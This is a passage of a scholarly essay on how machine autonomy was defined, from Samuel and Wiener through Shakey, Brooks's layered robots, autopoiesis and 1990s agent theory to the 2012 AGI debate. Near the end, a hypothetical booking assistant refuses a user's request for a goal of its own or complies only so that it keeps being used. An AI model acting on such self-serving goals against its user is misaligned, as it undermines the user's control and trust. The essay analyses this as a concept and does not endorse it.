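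Still, checkers was a poor example of a machine escaping control. The program chose its own moves, and Samuel had become less able to predict them, but he could stop it between moves and take as long as he liked without harm. The program was also weaker than its reputation suggested. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* re-examines its celebrated win against a human player named Nealey and finds that both sides blundered. A move that earlier commentators had admired as a masterstroke gave Nealey the chance of a draw. Wiener's case is stronger when he turns from games to processes that are fast, high-stakes and hard to reverse.

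Wiener's argument is weakest where he compares machines to slaves. He argues that a slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence is incompatible with complete subservience. His example is a clever Greek philosopher who runs the affairs of his less intelligent Roman master. But the philosopher had wishes of his own before he was enslaved, and Wiener gives no reason why a machine that gets better at checkers should acquire any. Samuel was more convincing on this point, at least about the machines of 1960.

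Samuel argued for a more general conclusion with a dilemma. Anyone who thinks a machine could do such things without instruction must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. The dilemma persuades only readers who find both options absurd, and Newell and Simon came close to accepting the second. According to Burck, they held that a person is no more or less determinate than a computer, since genes program him at birth and the rest depends on what he absorbs from life. If that is right, a machine's getting its aims from its programmer does not by itself show that it has no will, because human aims also come from something. Samuel allowed one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of people. He thought anyone building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the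 same night.

Wiener had once held much the same view of the will as Samuel. Samuel (1981), commenting on a 1952 paper by Wiener, quotes him as saying that the machine's dangers are not those of "an independent will" but come from human "stupidities and shortcomings" in material form. Samuel thought this conclusion still held, and accused those who shared Wiener's later fears of "flaying the computer for man's failings". But Wiener never blamed the machinery. In his bottle factory example, the owner orders maximum productivity and finds out too late what he has ordered.

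## Robots without a planner and the comparison with living things, 1966 to 2009

Between 1966 and 1972, researchers at SRI, an institute in California, built a robot called Shakey. Unlike Elsie or the Logic Theorist, it could both move around and reason. Nilsson's *Shakey the Robot* (1984) reprints parts of the project's reports, the first of which set the goal of building a machine that could "function independently in realistic environments".

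Shakey was a motorised cart with a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors like a cat's whiskers. A radio link connected it to a computer far too big for it to carry. The computer stored a model of Shakey's surroundings, including the rooms, doors and boxes, which the other programs could read and change. Once someone had given Shakey a task, the system worked in four stages:

1. Sense: vision programs used the camera's pictures to find objects and work out where the robot was.
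2. Update: the computer corrected its model to match.
3. Plan: a program called STRIPS searched for a series of actions that would complete the task.
4. Act: a program called PLANEX carried out the series.

STRIPS worked entirely inside the model. It had a description of what must be true before each action and what would be true afterwards. To get a box from one room into the next, STRIPS would look for an action with that result, such as pushing the box through the doorway. Shakey had to be beside the box to push it, so STRIPS would then look for a way to get Shakey there, and so on until it reached the situation in the model. The Logic Theorist had worked backwards from its theorems in much the same way. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) describe the resulting plan as a sequence of preprogrammed actions.

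Before each action, PLANEX compared the current state of the world with what the action required, according to Williams College's *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics*. Many actions, such as "PUSH" and "GO TO", combined smaller movements and had their own ways of correcting errors. The SRI team likened them to an animal's built-in ability to walk or eat. So even Shakey reasoned only about which actions to take and in what order, while routines that did not need STRIPS handled the details.

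Shakey did a good deal of reasoning to work out how to reach a goal, but a person had to supply the goal. It also needed very simple visual surroundings. The team painted the boxes and wedges plain red, grey or white, chose floor tiles without visible markings, and arranged the lighting to remove most shadows.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought these conditions hid a basic mistake. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he complains that Shakey and similar robots were extremely slow and spent most of their computing time on perception and building a model of the world. The planner could then ignore the real world and work in the model, which is safe only if the world stays still. In some experiments, a "gremlin" secretly moved one of Shakey's blocks, usually no more than once in a run of many hours. Shakey did not detect the move itself, but it might later detect the change if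 the block mattered to its task.

### Brooks's layers

In the mid-1980s, most AI researchers thought that a mobile robot needed separate systems for sensing, planning and execution. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, proposed dividing the control system by behaviour instead. One layer makes the robot avoid objects, a layer above it makes the robot wander, and a third makes it explore. Each layer connects sensing to action, so the robot can run as soon as its builders have finished the lowest one. According to Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, the proposal set off a "firestorm of interest".

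A layer consists of small modules that send one another messages along fixed connections. The modules share no memory, and no module controls the rest. A higher layer can replace a message in a lower layer with its own, but the lower layer keeps running. Brooks called this the subsumption architecture because the higher layers subsume, or take over, the roles of the lower ones.

The bottom layer, layer 0, keeps the robot from hitting things. Twelve sonar sensors measure the distance to nearby objects. A module called Feelforce treats each object as pushing the robot away with a force that falls with the square of the distance, and adds up these forces. If the total is large enough, the Runaway module sends a command to turn and move away. Another module, Collide, stops the robot when something is directly ahead. With only this layer running, the robot found a large empty space and stayed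 there until something came near. Two people could herd it through doorways.

Layer 1 makes the robot wander. It produces a new heading about every ten seconds, and its Avoid module combines that heading with the pushes from layer 0. The resulting command replaces Runaway's and usually sends the robot roughly along the new heading while steering it around obstacles.

Layer 2 gives the robot a destination. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, this layer stops the wandering and looks for a corridor of free space. The Pathplan module then sends headings toward its far end. Brooks had meant to find the corridors with stereo cameras, but that part was unfinished, so the robot used its sonar.

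Suppose the robot is crossing a laboratory when someone steps in front of it:

1. The sonar readings change, and Collide stops the robot if the person is directly ahead.
2. Feelforce adds the push from the person to the pushes from the walls and furniture.
3. Avoid combines the total with the heading from Pathplan, which gives a new heading to one side of the person.
4. The robot turns and moves forward along the new heading.
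5. Another module adds up the robot's actual movements, so Pathplan can correct for the detour and send a heading toward the original destination.

The robot never identifies the obstacle as a person or compares possible routes. Brooks reports that it still reached its destination, even when it had to squeeze between closely spaced obstacles. It hit nothing in several hours of operation, although he admits that the people it had to avoid were careful to move slowly.

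The robot got stuck when faulty sonar readings put its destination on the far side of a wall. The pull of the destination and the push of the wall almost cancelled out, so Avoid sent no heading and the robot stood still. After a few seconds, layer 2 gave up on that destination and started looking for another corridor, which was a good solution because the robot didn't need to reach any particular place.

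This robot did some planning, since Pathplan held a destination and worked toward it. Brooks's list of future layers also included making maps, reasoning about objects, and forming plans to change the world. But the robot had no central model or planner that every decision had to go through. It reasoned much less than Shakey did and needed fewer instructions, because once someone had switched it on, its layers acted as a standing order to go and look around.

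### Competence without central reasoning

By 1991, Brooks was arguing more generally that most of what people do all day is routine activity in a fairly harmless but changing world, not problem-solving or planning. He thought a complete internal model of such a world was impossible to obtain. He also thought it was unnecessary, because a robot can sense what it needs when it needs it, and separate parts that each respond to the world can together produce coherent behaviour. Since human intelligence evolved from abilities that other animals still have, he thought researchers should study those abilities first. Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney give this some support in *Layered Control Architectures in Robots and Vertebrates*, where they point to parallels between his architecture and the layered control systems in vertebrate brains.

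The robots show that some competent action needs no central reasoning. Whether most competent action can also happen without it depends on what tasks people and robots have to do other than crossing rooms.

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh answered Brooks in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), published in the same journal volume as Brooks's *Intelligence without representation*. Kirsh understood Brooks to claim that about 97% of human activity needs no concepts. For Kirsh, having a concept partly means recognising what different things have in common and considering whether other things have it too. Someone with the concept of red can see that an apple is red and imagine the same apple green.

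Kirsh conceded that a robot could handle any task like a jigsaw puzzle if it looked for the right features at the right time, even if the task seemed to call for thought. People can do a jigsaw almost entirely by eye. They do not have to look ahead, because a piece either fits or does not, and a correct placement never spoils a later one.

The trouble starts when the surroundings do not contain the information that the task requires. Kirsh lists five kinds of activity where this happens:

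- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict
- preparing for things that are out of sight or still to come
- using advice or a recipe, which somebody wrote from a different point of view
- solving problems, such as how much paper it will take to wrap a parcel
- creative activity, including much of our use of language

A robot like Brooks's might pour and stir tea well. But serving tea to guests also requires working out how many cups to put on the tray, and the guests can't be seen from the kitchen. It also helps to think about the route to the parlour before stacking the cups, because they have to stay on the tray all the way there.

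Conflicting desires are another difficulty. Kirsh says that a simple robot would choose its actions as a person might choose a snack from the refrigerator, by acting on the strongest current need. If it was hungrier than it was thirsty, it would eat. This does not explain how someone turns down a nasty breakfast to get a voucher for a five-course lunch, because she has to compare the breakfast in front of her with a lunch that does not exist yet. Kirsh adds that a robot with many desires would need to make such comparisons whether it was following its owner's orders or had desires of its own.

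If Kirsh is right, whether a task requires reasoning does not depend on who set it. A butler acting on orders and a host acting on his own both have to count the guests. A machine has to reason when the cues available to it are not enough to guide its actions, which can happen even when it is following a very detailed order. If the cues are good enough, a machine that nobody commands can act without reasoning.

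Neither writer could prove a figure such as 97%, and Kirsh says the answer depends on how one counts abilities. But his examples are ordinary, and it is hard to see how a robot could use more layers of the same kind to work out how many people are sitting in another room. Some engineers had already begun putting a planner on top of a reactive system. Brooks dismissed this as merely pushing the limitations of the reasoning system a little further into the future, which was too pessimistic. In 2005 a driverless car called Stanley won the Grand Challenge, a desert race run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2016) describe its software as a combination of subsumption and deliberative planning.

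### What a cell does that a robot does not

Brooks's robot moved around without being told where to go, but only because people had built it to do so. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, think that being built to do so rules out autonomy in any strong sense. They complain that roboticists use "autonomous" to mean anything from "untethered" to "self-recharging", and they count Grey Walter's tortoises among the ancestors of such machines. They reserve the strong sense for systems that follow laws set up by their own activity, with living things as the clearest examples.

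The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used the term *autopoiesis*, or self-production, for a kind of organisation in which a network of processes produces the parts and the boundary on which it depends. A single cell is an example. It turns nutrients into the proteins and fats that make it up. Some of the fats form a membrane around the cell's contents, and some of the proteins speed up the reactions that produce more fats and proteins. These reactions would stop if the membrane did not keep their ingredients together, and the membrane would decay if the reactions stopped.

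Di Paolo and Iizuka's definition of autonomy is a little broader than this. Every process in an autonomous system must depend on at least one other process in the system, though it may also need things from outside, such as food. The system must also be precarious, meaning that its processes would run down if separated from the rest. A robot vacuum cleaner meets neither condition, because its battery does not make its brushes, and the brushes would last for years if removed from the machine.

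The definition may still be too broad. Di Paolo and Iizuka accept that a set of chemical reactions can count as closed in their sense when each reaction supplies something that another needs. They suspect that a system must also build its own physical body before it makes sense to talk about its behaviour, and say that the definition may need refining.

Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy: a review and a reappraisal*, found that researchers in artificial life had no agreed definition of autonomy, and proposed sorting the existing definitions into two groups. Definitions of *behavioural autonomy* are based on what a system does, such as coping without help, and they make the differences between robots and organisms seem minor. Definitions of *constitutive autonomy* are based on whether a system produces and maintains itself, which makes the same differences absolute. Froese and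 his colleagues argue that this distinction resolves the apparent conflict. This seems right, because the two kinds of autonomy can occur separately. A robot can manage alone for months without producing any of its own parts, and a yeast cell in a brewery produces all of its own parts while the brewer controls almost everything that happens to it.

### An agent that gives itself orders

Di Paolo and Iizuka simulated a robot that issues its own instructions. They did this to show what is wrong with trying to close the gap by building such a robot.

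Di Paolo and Iizuka's agent moved left and right beneath falling shapes. They used simulated evolution to develop a control network that would make the agent catch circles and avoid diamonds when it received the signal 0, and do the opposite when it received the signal 1. The best agents succeeded more than 85% of the time. At this stage the signal was an external command. Di Paolo and Iizuka then connected the signal input to a small circuit of two artificial neurons, whose activity rose and fell in a regular cycle. When a shape came into view, the circuit settled on a high or a low signal, depending on where it was in its cycle. The agent now sometimes went after circles and sometimes avoided them, and an observer might well have called it capricious.

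Di Paolo and Iizuka deny that the agent was autonomous, even though nobody was telling it what to catch any more. They point out that the circuit could just as well have sent its signals by remote control from another room. They had only replaced a human controller with a module that directed the rest of the system. They conclude that autonomy depends on how the whole system is organised and is not a function that a designer can add.

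Di Paolo and Iizuka preferred a second model, in which a simulated robot chose between two lights. The connections between its neurons changed only when the neurons' activity fell outside two ranges, one for each light. Over 100 trials, the robot went to one light about 25 times in a row, then to the other about 35 times, and then switched again. In the middle of a run, it headed for its current favourite almost wherever the lights were, but near a switch their positions mattered much more. No part of the network stored the preference or issued a command to change it. But they do not call this robot autonomous either, because they had picked the two ranges themselves and nothing in the robot depended on light as an animal depends on food.

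The remote-control test is probably too strict by itself. If surgeons could move the part of a woman's brain that regulates hunger into another room and connect it to her by radio, her hunger would surely still be hers. The capricious agent's choice of shape was not connected to any needs, because it had none. Still, its makers had removed the external commands, which is all that autonomy in the ordinary engineering sense requires. That change would matter to someone who wanted the agent to catch circles and could no longer tell it to.

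### Whose goals?

Bacteria have the connection that these models lack. *E. coli* swims in short, fairly straight runs, and between runs it tumbles into a random new direction. Receptors on its surface detect substances such as sugars, and a chain of chemical reactions links the receptors to the motors that drive it. If the concentration has been rising over the last few seconds, the bacterium tumbles less often. Runs toward food therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the bacterium drifts toward the food. It then uses the food to maintain its receptors and motors.

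Nobody commands the bacterium, and it reasons hardly more than a thermostat does. It can make a mistake like Elsie's by swimming toward some chemicals that resemble food but cannot nourish it. But a bacterium that goes without food for long enough falls apart, whereas Elsie stayed intact when its battery went flat, and Walter could recharge it at any time.

This difference is the main reason for thinking that only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own. Di Paolo and Iizuka say that a designed robot's goals come from its designer and are extrinsic to it. *Do AI agents have minds?*, an article dated November 2026, argues that an agent's goals must rest on what it cares about. A chess computer works toward checkmate, but it loses nothing if it is checkmated. If an agent can care only about what makes a difference to it, and things make a difference only to a system that has to keep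 itself going, then the chess computer has no goals of its own.

Both of those conditions are open to doubt. People care about many things that do nothing to keep them alive, and a hunger striker may die for something she cares about. The bacterium constantly maintains itself, but it is far from clear that it cares about anything. A defender could reply that only creatures with something to lose could ever have begun to care, and that the hunger striker is a distant descendant of such creatures. That may be true, but the evidence for it is that everything known to care has been alive, which we would also expect if nobody had yet built the right machine. Di Paolo and Iizuka allow that a system might generate an identity through its behaviour or social interactions, but say that nobody yet knows whether this can happen without a body that builds itself.

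Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour, reject the argument at an earlier point. For them, a goal is something that guides the choice of means, keeps doing so when obstacles get in the way, and stops once the system has reached it. Pathplan's destination does all of this. It would do the same if the robot had grown like a plant and could repair itself, so a functionalist sees no reason to make self-maintenance part of what a goal is. Brooks made a similar point when he wrote that an observer can legitimately talk about an agent's beliefs and goals even if the agent manipulates no symbols for them. The origin of a goal is no better as a test, because the bacterium's attraction to sugar came from evolution and not from any choice of its own.

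Functionalists can give the same kind of account of caring. A father who cares about his daughter pays attention to news of her, drops other things when she needs him, and will not trade her welfare for small gains. If a machine did all this for something, a functionalist would say it cared. The other side would say it only behaved as if it did, because nothing could go well or badly for the machine itself.

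So the claim about self-maintaining systems is plausible if a goal is one's own only when one has a stake in it. It is false if having a goal of one's own just means that the goal guides what one does without anyone's having chosen it for the occasion, because Brooks's robot picked its destinations in that way. (*Motivational autonomy*, a term from research on software agents, asks for more than this, since it also requires an agent to have reasons of its own for adopting other people's goals.)

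Even a machine that maintained itself could have goals that were not its own. A robot vacuum cleaner that made its own brushes and battery might have a stake in staying in working order, but the goal of a clean carpet would still come from its owner. If it got its energy from the dust, cleaning would matter to it in much the way that finding sugar matters to a bacterium. It would clean when it was short of energy, regardless of its schedule, and might leave half the room dirty once it had enough. However, an engineer could program an ordinary vacuum cleaner to behave in exactly this way, and its owner could not tell the two apart by how they cleaned.

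## How agent researchers defined autonomy, 1991 to 2012

In the 1990s, computer scientists began building software agents, programs that gathered information or filtered email while their users did something else. Researchers routinely called these programs autonomous but did not agree on what that meant. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) collected ten definitions of an agent. One from 1991 described autonomous agents as systems capable of "autonomous, purposeful action in the real world", which leaves "autonomous" undefined. A mailing list for agent researchers declined to give an authoritative definition in its frequently asked questions.

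One of the ten definitions came from a white paper by Sankar Virdhagriswaran, who worked at a software company. He wrote that "agent" stood for two abilities, executing autonomously and reasoning about some subject. He called these "orthogonal concepts", meaning that either could vary without the other. Barbara Hayes-Roth of Stanford, however, required an intelligent agent to reason continuously to decide what to do. Definitions of autonomy also varied. A thermostat meets some of them, while others require a machine to learn or have its own goals.

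### Control over one's own actions

Pattie Maes (1994), in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, also begins with a circular definition, calling an agent autonomous if it "operates completely autonomously", but she adds that the agent must decide for itself how to act on what it senses in order to serve its goals. She contrasts this with traditional AI programs for tasks such as medical diagnosis, which are active only when a human operator poses a problem. The operator notices something in the world, describes it in symbols the program can use, and carries out whatever the program recommends. An autonomous agent has its own sensors and motors and must work out which problem to deal with next. By this standard, the Logic Theorist was a traditional program and Elsie was an autonomous agent.

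Maes did not think this took much reasoning. One of her examples is a wall-following robot built by Maja Mataric. One module steers the robot toward the wall when it is too far away, and another steers it away when it is too close. Neither module follows walls on its own, but together they do so reliably. Maes also kept learning separate, calling an agent "adaptive" if it gets better at achieving its goals with experience. A thermostat might meet her one-sentence definition, since it turns a temperature into a switch position without anyone's help, but it does not fit the rest of her description, in which an agent typically has to handle many conflicting goals at once.

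To separate agents from ordinary programs, Franklin and Graesser defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", in ways that affect what it senses later. A payroll program does not qualify because its output does not normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then stops until somebody calls it again. A spelling checker run on a finished document does not qualify for the same reasons, but one that corrects mistakes as the writer types might.

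Franklin and Graesser count goals that a designer has built in as part of an agent's "own agenda". They accept that a thermostat therefore meets every condition, and so does a bacterium. To pick out more interesting agents, they suggest adding further properties such as learning or planning. In their list of properties, "autonomous" means only that the agent "exercises control over its own actions", and "learning" is a separate entry. They also quote a similar definition by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, whose agents work without direct intervention and have some control over their own actions and internal state, and neither definition requires reasoning.

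In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders called an agent autonomous if it can change its state without an outside stimulus. A basic thermostat fails this test because it does nothing until the temperature changes, though it passes Franklin and Graesser's test because nobody has to supply its input. A thermostat with a built-in clock that turns the heating down at eleven every night would pass, as would a swinging pendulum, so the definition doesn't require reasoning. Floridi and Sanders treated learning from interaction as a separate condition, which they called adaptability.

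### Experience and motivation

In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined an agent as autonomous to the extent that it relies on its own experience rather than on knowledge its designer built in. An ordinary thermostat is not autonomous by this definition, but one that learned when the family usually came home would have a little autonomy. The agent need not reason, since it could learn by trial and error. But learning is a large part of what people mean by intelligence, so their definition of autonomy does include some intelligence.

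Their definition also leaves out commands. Samuel's checkers program would count as fairly autonomous because it adjusted its own weights after games, even though it played only when somebody started it. A chess program with all its knowledge built in would have very little autonomy, even if it calculated deeply and started its own games.

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, were more interested in where goals come from. They used Z, a mathematical language for specifying software, and built their definition in three steps:

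1. An object is anything with a set of features and a set of actions it is capable of.
2. An agent is an object with at least one goal, so that *goals* ≠ ∅. A goal is a state of affairs to bring about.
3. An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, so that *motivations* ≠ ∅. A motivation is a desire or preference that can lead it to generate or adopt goals.

Under the second step, almost anything useful can be an agent. A coffee cup is an agent while it holds someone's coffee, because it serves that person's purpose, and a rock is an agent while a camper uses it to hammer in tent pegs. Luck and d'Inverno say that an agent need not be intelligent. They do not think the cup literally has a goal, and people may disagree about whether it is serving one. A waiter will leave a half-full cup of lemon tea if he thinks it is still storing a customer's drink, but may take it away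 if he thinks it serves nobody.

The third step stops a regress. The cup gets its goal from the customer, who may have adopted hers from someone else, and so on, but eventually there must be an agent who generated a goal instead of adopting one. Luck and d'Inverno say that agents generate goals from motivations, which do not themselves describe a state of the world. Greed, for example, does not specify anything to bring about, but it might give someone the goal of robbing a bank.

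Luck and d'Inverno's example of an autonomous machine is a factory robot with three motivations. "Achievement" gives it the goal of fitting tyres to cars, "hunger" makes it recharge when its power runs low, and "self-preservation" makes it pause before it overheats. They call the robot autonomous because it generates these goals in response to its environment and nobody imposes them. That conclusion seems hasty. The robot does switch goals by itself, but fitting tyres looks like the factory's goal rather than the robot's own.

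A thermostat is supposed to fail this test because it only serves the occupant's goal. But if a built-in preference for fitted tyres counts as a motivation, it is hard to see why a built-in preference for 20 degrees should not. That preference even generates a goal, to have the heating on, whenever the room gets cold. Luck and d'Inverno admit that they have not explained how motivations generate goals, and without that explanation it is difficult to say which built-in preferences count as motivations.

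Reasoning is not strictly necessary for generating goals either. In *Autonomy: Variable and Generative*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe describe motivations as having strengths that can change. Hunger, for example, grows while the agent goes without food and shrinks when it eats. An agent could generate goals by acting on whichever motivation was strongest, much as Kirsh's simple robot would choose a snack.

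Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe also compare their view with the idea that autonomy is independence and comes in degrees. Barber and Martin, for instance, had measured an agent's autonomy by its share in making a decision. An agent that decides alone has complete autonomy, one that shares the decision has less as more agents take part, and one that has no say is "command driven". Luck and his colleagues think this idea is useful in practice but is not what autonomy really is. In their view, an agent that generated its own goal stays autonomous even if it needs help to achieve it. They hold that autonomy has no degrees because an agent either can generate goals or cannot.

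### Castelfranchi's relational theory

The Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi defined autonomy as a relation in which *x* is autonomous from *y* with respect to *r*. He set out this theory in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) and restated it in a comment printed in Duch, Tan and Franklin's *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy: Commentary and Response* (2012). *y* may be another agent or the physical surroundings, and *r* may be a skill, a resource, planning, or permission to act. For example, a student can be autonomous from her teacher with respect to algebra and still need the teacher's permission to leave the room.

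Castelfranchi distinguishes two main kinds of autonomy according to what *y* is. The first is autonomy from stimuli, which an agent lacks if events in its surroundings determine what it does. An agent with goals and beliefs can respond to the same event in different ways. Someone who sees a cake may eat it, leave it, or hide it from the children, depending on what she wants and whom she expects home. A thermostat lacks this autonomy because, once somebody has set it, the temperature determines everything it does.

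The second kind is social autonomy, or autonomy from other agents who might influence, control or exploit the agent. A thermostat has a little of this, because it switches the heating on without the occupant's command, although the occupant still sets the temperature.

Social autonomy can be executive or motivational. An agent has executive autonomy if it can choose how to reach a goal that someone else has set. It has motivational autonomy, which Castelfranchi also calls goal autonomy, if it acts on its own motives, so that it takes on other people's goals only for its own reasons.

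*Bounded autonomy* (2007) summarises how one agent adopts another's goal, as described in a book by Castelfranchi and Rosaria Conte. An agent adopts your goal if it wants you to achieve that goal for as long as it believes you want to. If it learns that you have changed your mind, it drops the goal. You may also influence the agent to adopt a goal that is against its interests, particularly since agents can be wrong about their interests. Conte and Castelfranchi call the autonomy of even a motivationally autonomous agent bounded because the agent can end up doing what somebody else wants.

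Castelfranchi also describes autonomy in forming beliefs. An agent has this if it has its own sources of information, supports its beliefs with evidence and argument, and can resist false information and bad suggestions. This matters for motivational autonomy because anyone who controls what an agent believes has considerable control over what it chooses. For example, an adviser who convinces a king that his brother is plotting against him can influence what the king does without giving him orders.

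Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, trace all these forms of autonomy to an agent's powers and resources, both internal, such as skills and knowledge, and external. An agent that lacks something it needs for a goal depends on whoever can provide it. Joining a group restricts what an agent may do, but it can also provide resources the agent lacked and so make it more autonomous than it was alone.

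In this theory, only some kinds of autonomy require reasoning. An agent cannot base its beliefs on evidence without drawing conclusions. Deciding whether to adopt another agent's goal also takes some reasoning, because the agent has to judge whether helping would serve its own ends. Elsie needed no reasoning to be autonomous from people in recharging, which it managed with a pair of amplifiers. This is a better answer than a single yes or no about whether autonomy requires intelligence, and it is probably the most useful idea from the agent research of the 1990s.

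### A request to a booking assistant

Suppose a sales manager asks a software assistant to book her on the 7:10 train to Leeds on Friday so she can meet a customer there. The assistant can read her calendar and the train timetable, and her company pays for the tickets.

The assistant might follow the request and book the 7:10 on Friday, choosing the seat, the type of ticket and the website itself. It has executive autonomy from the manager over those choices, but not over the day or the train.

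The assistant might instead reinterpret the request. The calendar shows that the customer has moved the meeting to Thursday, so the assistant books the 7:10 on Thursday and tells the manager why. This takes more executive autonomy, because the assistant chose the day, and autonomy in forming beliefs, because it trusted the calendar over what the manager said. It also takes reasoning to work out why she wanted the ticket and conclude that she had made a mistake. That conclusion could be wrong, since she may have arranged to see somebody else in Leeds on Friday. But the goal of getting her to her meeting is still hers, so reinterpreting a request does not show motivational autonomy.

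Declining the request need not show motivational autonomy either. If the assistant refuses to pay because the fare is over the company's limit, it is autonomous from the manager over spending but is obeying the company. If it refuses because a strike has stopped the trains on Friday, it has relied on its own beliefs to serve her goal. Its refusal would show motivational autonomy only if it weighed her goal against a goal of its own. For example, it might want as few of its bookings as possible to be cancelled, and she cancels a lot. Even then, somebody would have to show that this goal was the assistant's own and not one its makers had given it, which is the same difficulty as with the tyre-fitting robot.

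An assistant with motivational autonomy might also carry out every request exactly, because it wanted the manager to keep using it. So nobody could tell from its bookings alone whether it had goals of its own.

### The 2012 exchange

By 2012, researchers who wanted to build artificial general intelligence were also arguing about autonomy. In *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy: A Comparative Review*, Thórisson and Helgason (2012) compared nine cognitive architectures, large software systems that combine functions such as memory, learning and planning to handle tasks in more than one field. They organised the comparison around autonomy because they thought no system could be generally intelligent without it.

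Thórisson and Helgason call a washing machine automatic rather than autonomous, though it runs by itself once somebody has started it. They say that even a car that could drive itself from Boston to San Francisco might be merely automatic. They think autonomy also requires learning. An autonomous system performs tasks while both the tasks and the surroundings vary in unforeseen ways, and it uses what worked before to get better at achieving its high-level goals. An ordinary thermostat is not autonomous because it never gets better at heating the room.

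Their example of an autonomous machine is an imaginary exploration robot that could work on Mars, in the Sahara, the Amazon jungle or deep in the ocean. Nobody knows beforehand where it will go, so it has to learn on arrival. They say it also has to reason, because it cannot learn by trial and error when a mistake would be irreversible, and because it has to infer many causes it cannot observe.

Thórisson and Helgason say their definition provides "the necessary link between autonomy and intelligence". It does so only because they had already called adaptation a critical feature of intelligence and then made learning part of autonomy. Since the link comes from the definition, it does not show whether a machine that learns will begin to act without orders. If the self-driving car got better with every trip across America, it would come much closer to meeting their definition, even though a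 passenger still chose every destination.

Duch and colleagues published nine comments on the review, together with a reply by Thórisson and Helgason. Castelfranchi complained that the review ignored the debate of the 1990s, had no proper analysis of autonomy and gave too little attention to motivation. Thórisson and Helgason had stressed that an autonomous system must manage limited time, energy and processing power, but Castelfranchi pointed out that these are only means. He said that an agent short of energy has to decide which goals to spend it on. Thórisson and Helgason answered that they were not interested in defining autonomy for its own sake, and that finer distinctions like his seemed "a bit over the top" given how primitive current architectures were.

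Antonio Chella, of the University of Palermo, called the review's definition a "smart shortcut" and argued that a seriously autonomous agent needs a body so that it can pursue its own goals through long and close interaction with its surroundings. His view is close to that of those who call only self-maintaining systems autonomous in the strong sense. One of his examples was Ecobot, which was designed to find insects and turn them into energy, much as the imaginary vacuum cleaner would run on dust. Another was a starfish-shaped robot that built a model of its own body's layout by moving at random, and updated the model after damage.

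Chella's definition of autonomy is one of the more demanding, since it requires a body, development and some intelligence. He thought insects were poor candidates, despite their impressive bodies, because they had no cognitive capabilities. Thórisson and Helgason replied that they saw no reason to think intelligence needed a particular kind of body. Chella's main argument against agents without bodies was that there was no evidence they could ever be really autonomous. This was fair in 2012, but it does not show that they could not be.

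Vassilis Cutsuridis, of King's College London, wanted researchers to start with reasoning and the abilities it depends on, such as perception, attention, memory and decision making. In his view, starting with real-time operation and learning, as Thórisson and Helgason did, was like building a house from the roof down and would produce "empty shells" with no reasoning powers. Thórisson and Helgason replied that leaving practical operation until last could be disastrous, because engineers might find it extremely difficult to add later. They also thought "reasoning" was too coarse a concept to show what existing systems lacked.

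Cutsuridis's own example weakens his case. He had built a control system for the humanoid robot iCub, which recognised, located, attended to, reached for and grasped objects in a sequence that someone outside it had dictated. These abilities may have been a good foundation for reasoning, but the robot was still following orders, and Cutsuridis does not explain in his comment how more of the same abilities would have changed that.

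In his comment "Autonomy and Intelligence", Pei Wang of Temple University agreed with most of the review. He defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt while working with too little knowledge and too few resources, so he agreed that a truly intelligent system must learn and manage its resources. But he denied that a system becomes more intelligent just because it can change more of itself, since the changes may be bad. He added that however autonomous a system is, "it needs an invariant core".

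Wang's own reasoning system, NARS, illustrates how autonomy can change separately from reasoning. NARS divides its processing time among its tasks according to their priority. In the older version, a user could set a new task's priority, while the newer version can treat the user's figure as a recommendation and decide the priority itself. That change gives NARS more autonomy from its user over how it spends its time, but does not by itself make it any better at drawing conclusions.

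In their reply, Thórisson and Helgason agreed with Wang that how much a system can modify itself does not directly determine its intelligence, and said they had been discussing autonomy, not intelligence. They also agreed that every AI system needs some fixed principles if people want to predict what it will do. They still thought that a system that could modify itself had more potential for intelligence than one that could not. This claim is more modest and more plausible than the link they had built into their definition.

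Another commentator, Nikolaos Mavridis of New York University Abu Dhabi, asked why an autonomous system should have to operate in isolation, when people achieve so much by working together. Thórisson and Helgason answered that a fully autonomous system can accept goals from others, but should also make its own and decide each time whether to accept someone else's. This standard is very close to Castelfranchi's motivational autonomy, although they had just told him his distinctions were unnecessary. It is also stricter than the one in their review. Their exploration robot receives its high-level goals before it sets out, so it would be fully autonomous only if it could refuse them.

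## Would an intelligent machine have goals of its own? The dispute since 2008

In December 2014, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, replied to public warnings about AI from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. He argued that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy" (extracts reprinted in UW CSE, *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*, 2014). He compared the idea of an AI starting to act for its own purposes to that of a calculator starting to make its own calculations. By autonomy he meant that a machine creates its own goals and has its own will, which is close to what Castelfranchi called motivational autonomy.

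In a 2017 lecture, Etzioni said that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was intelligent in a narrow way, like a savant, but not autonomous. He described it as a fancy calculator that did not even know it had won. He thought people confuse intelligence with autonomy because the intelligence they know best is that of other people, who are also autonomous.

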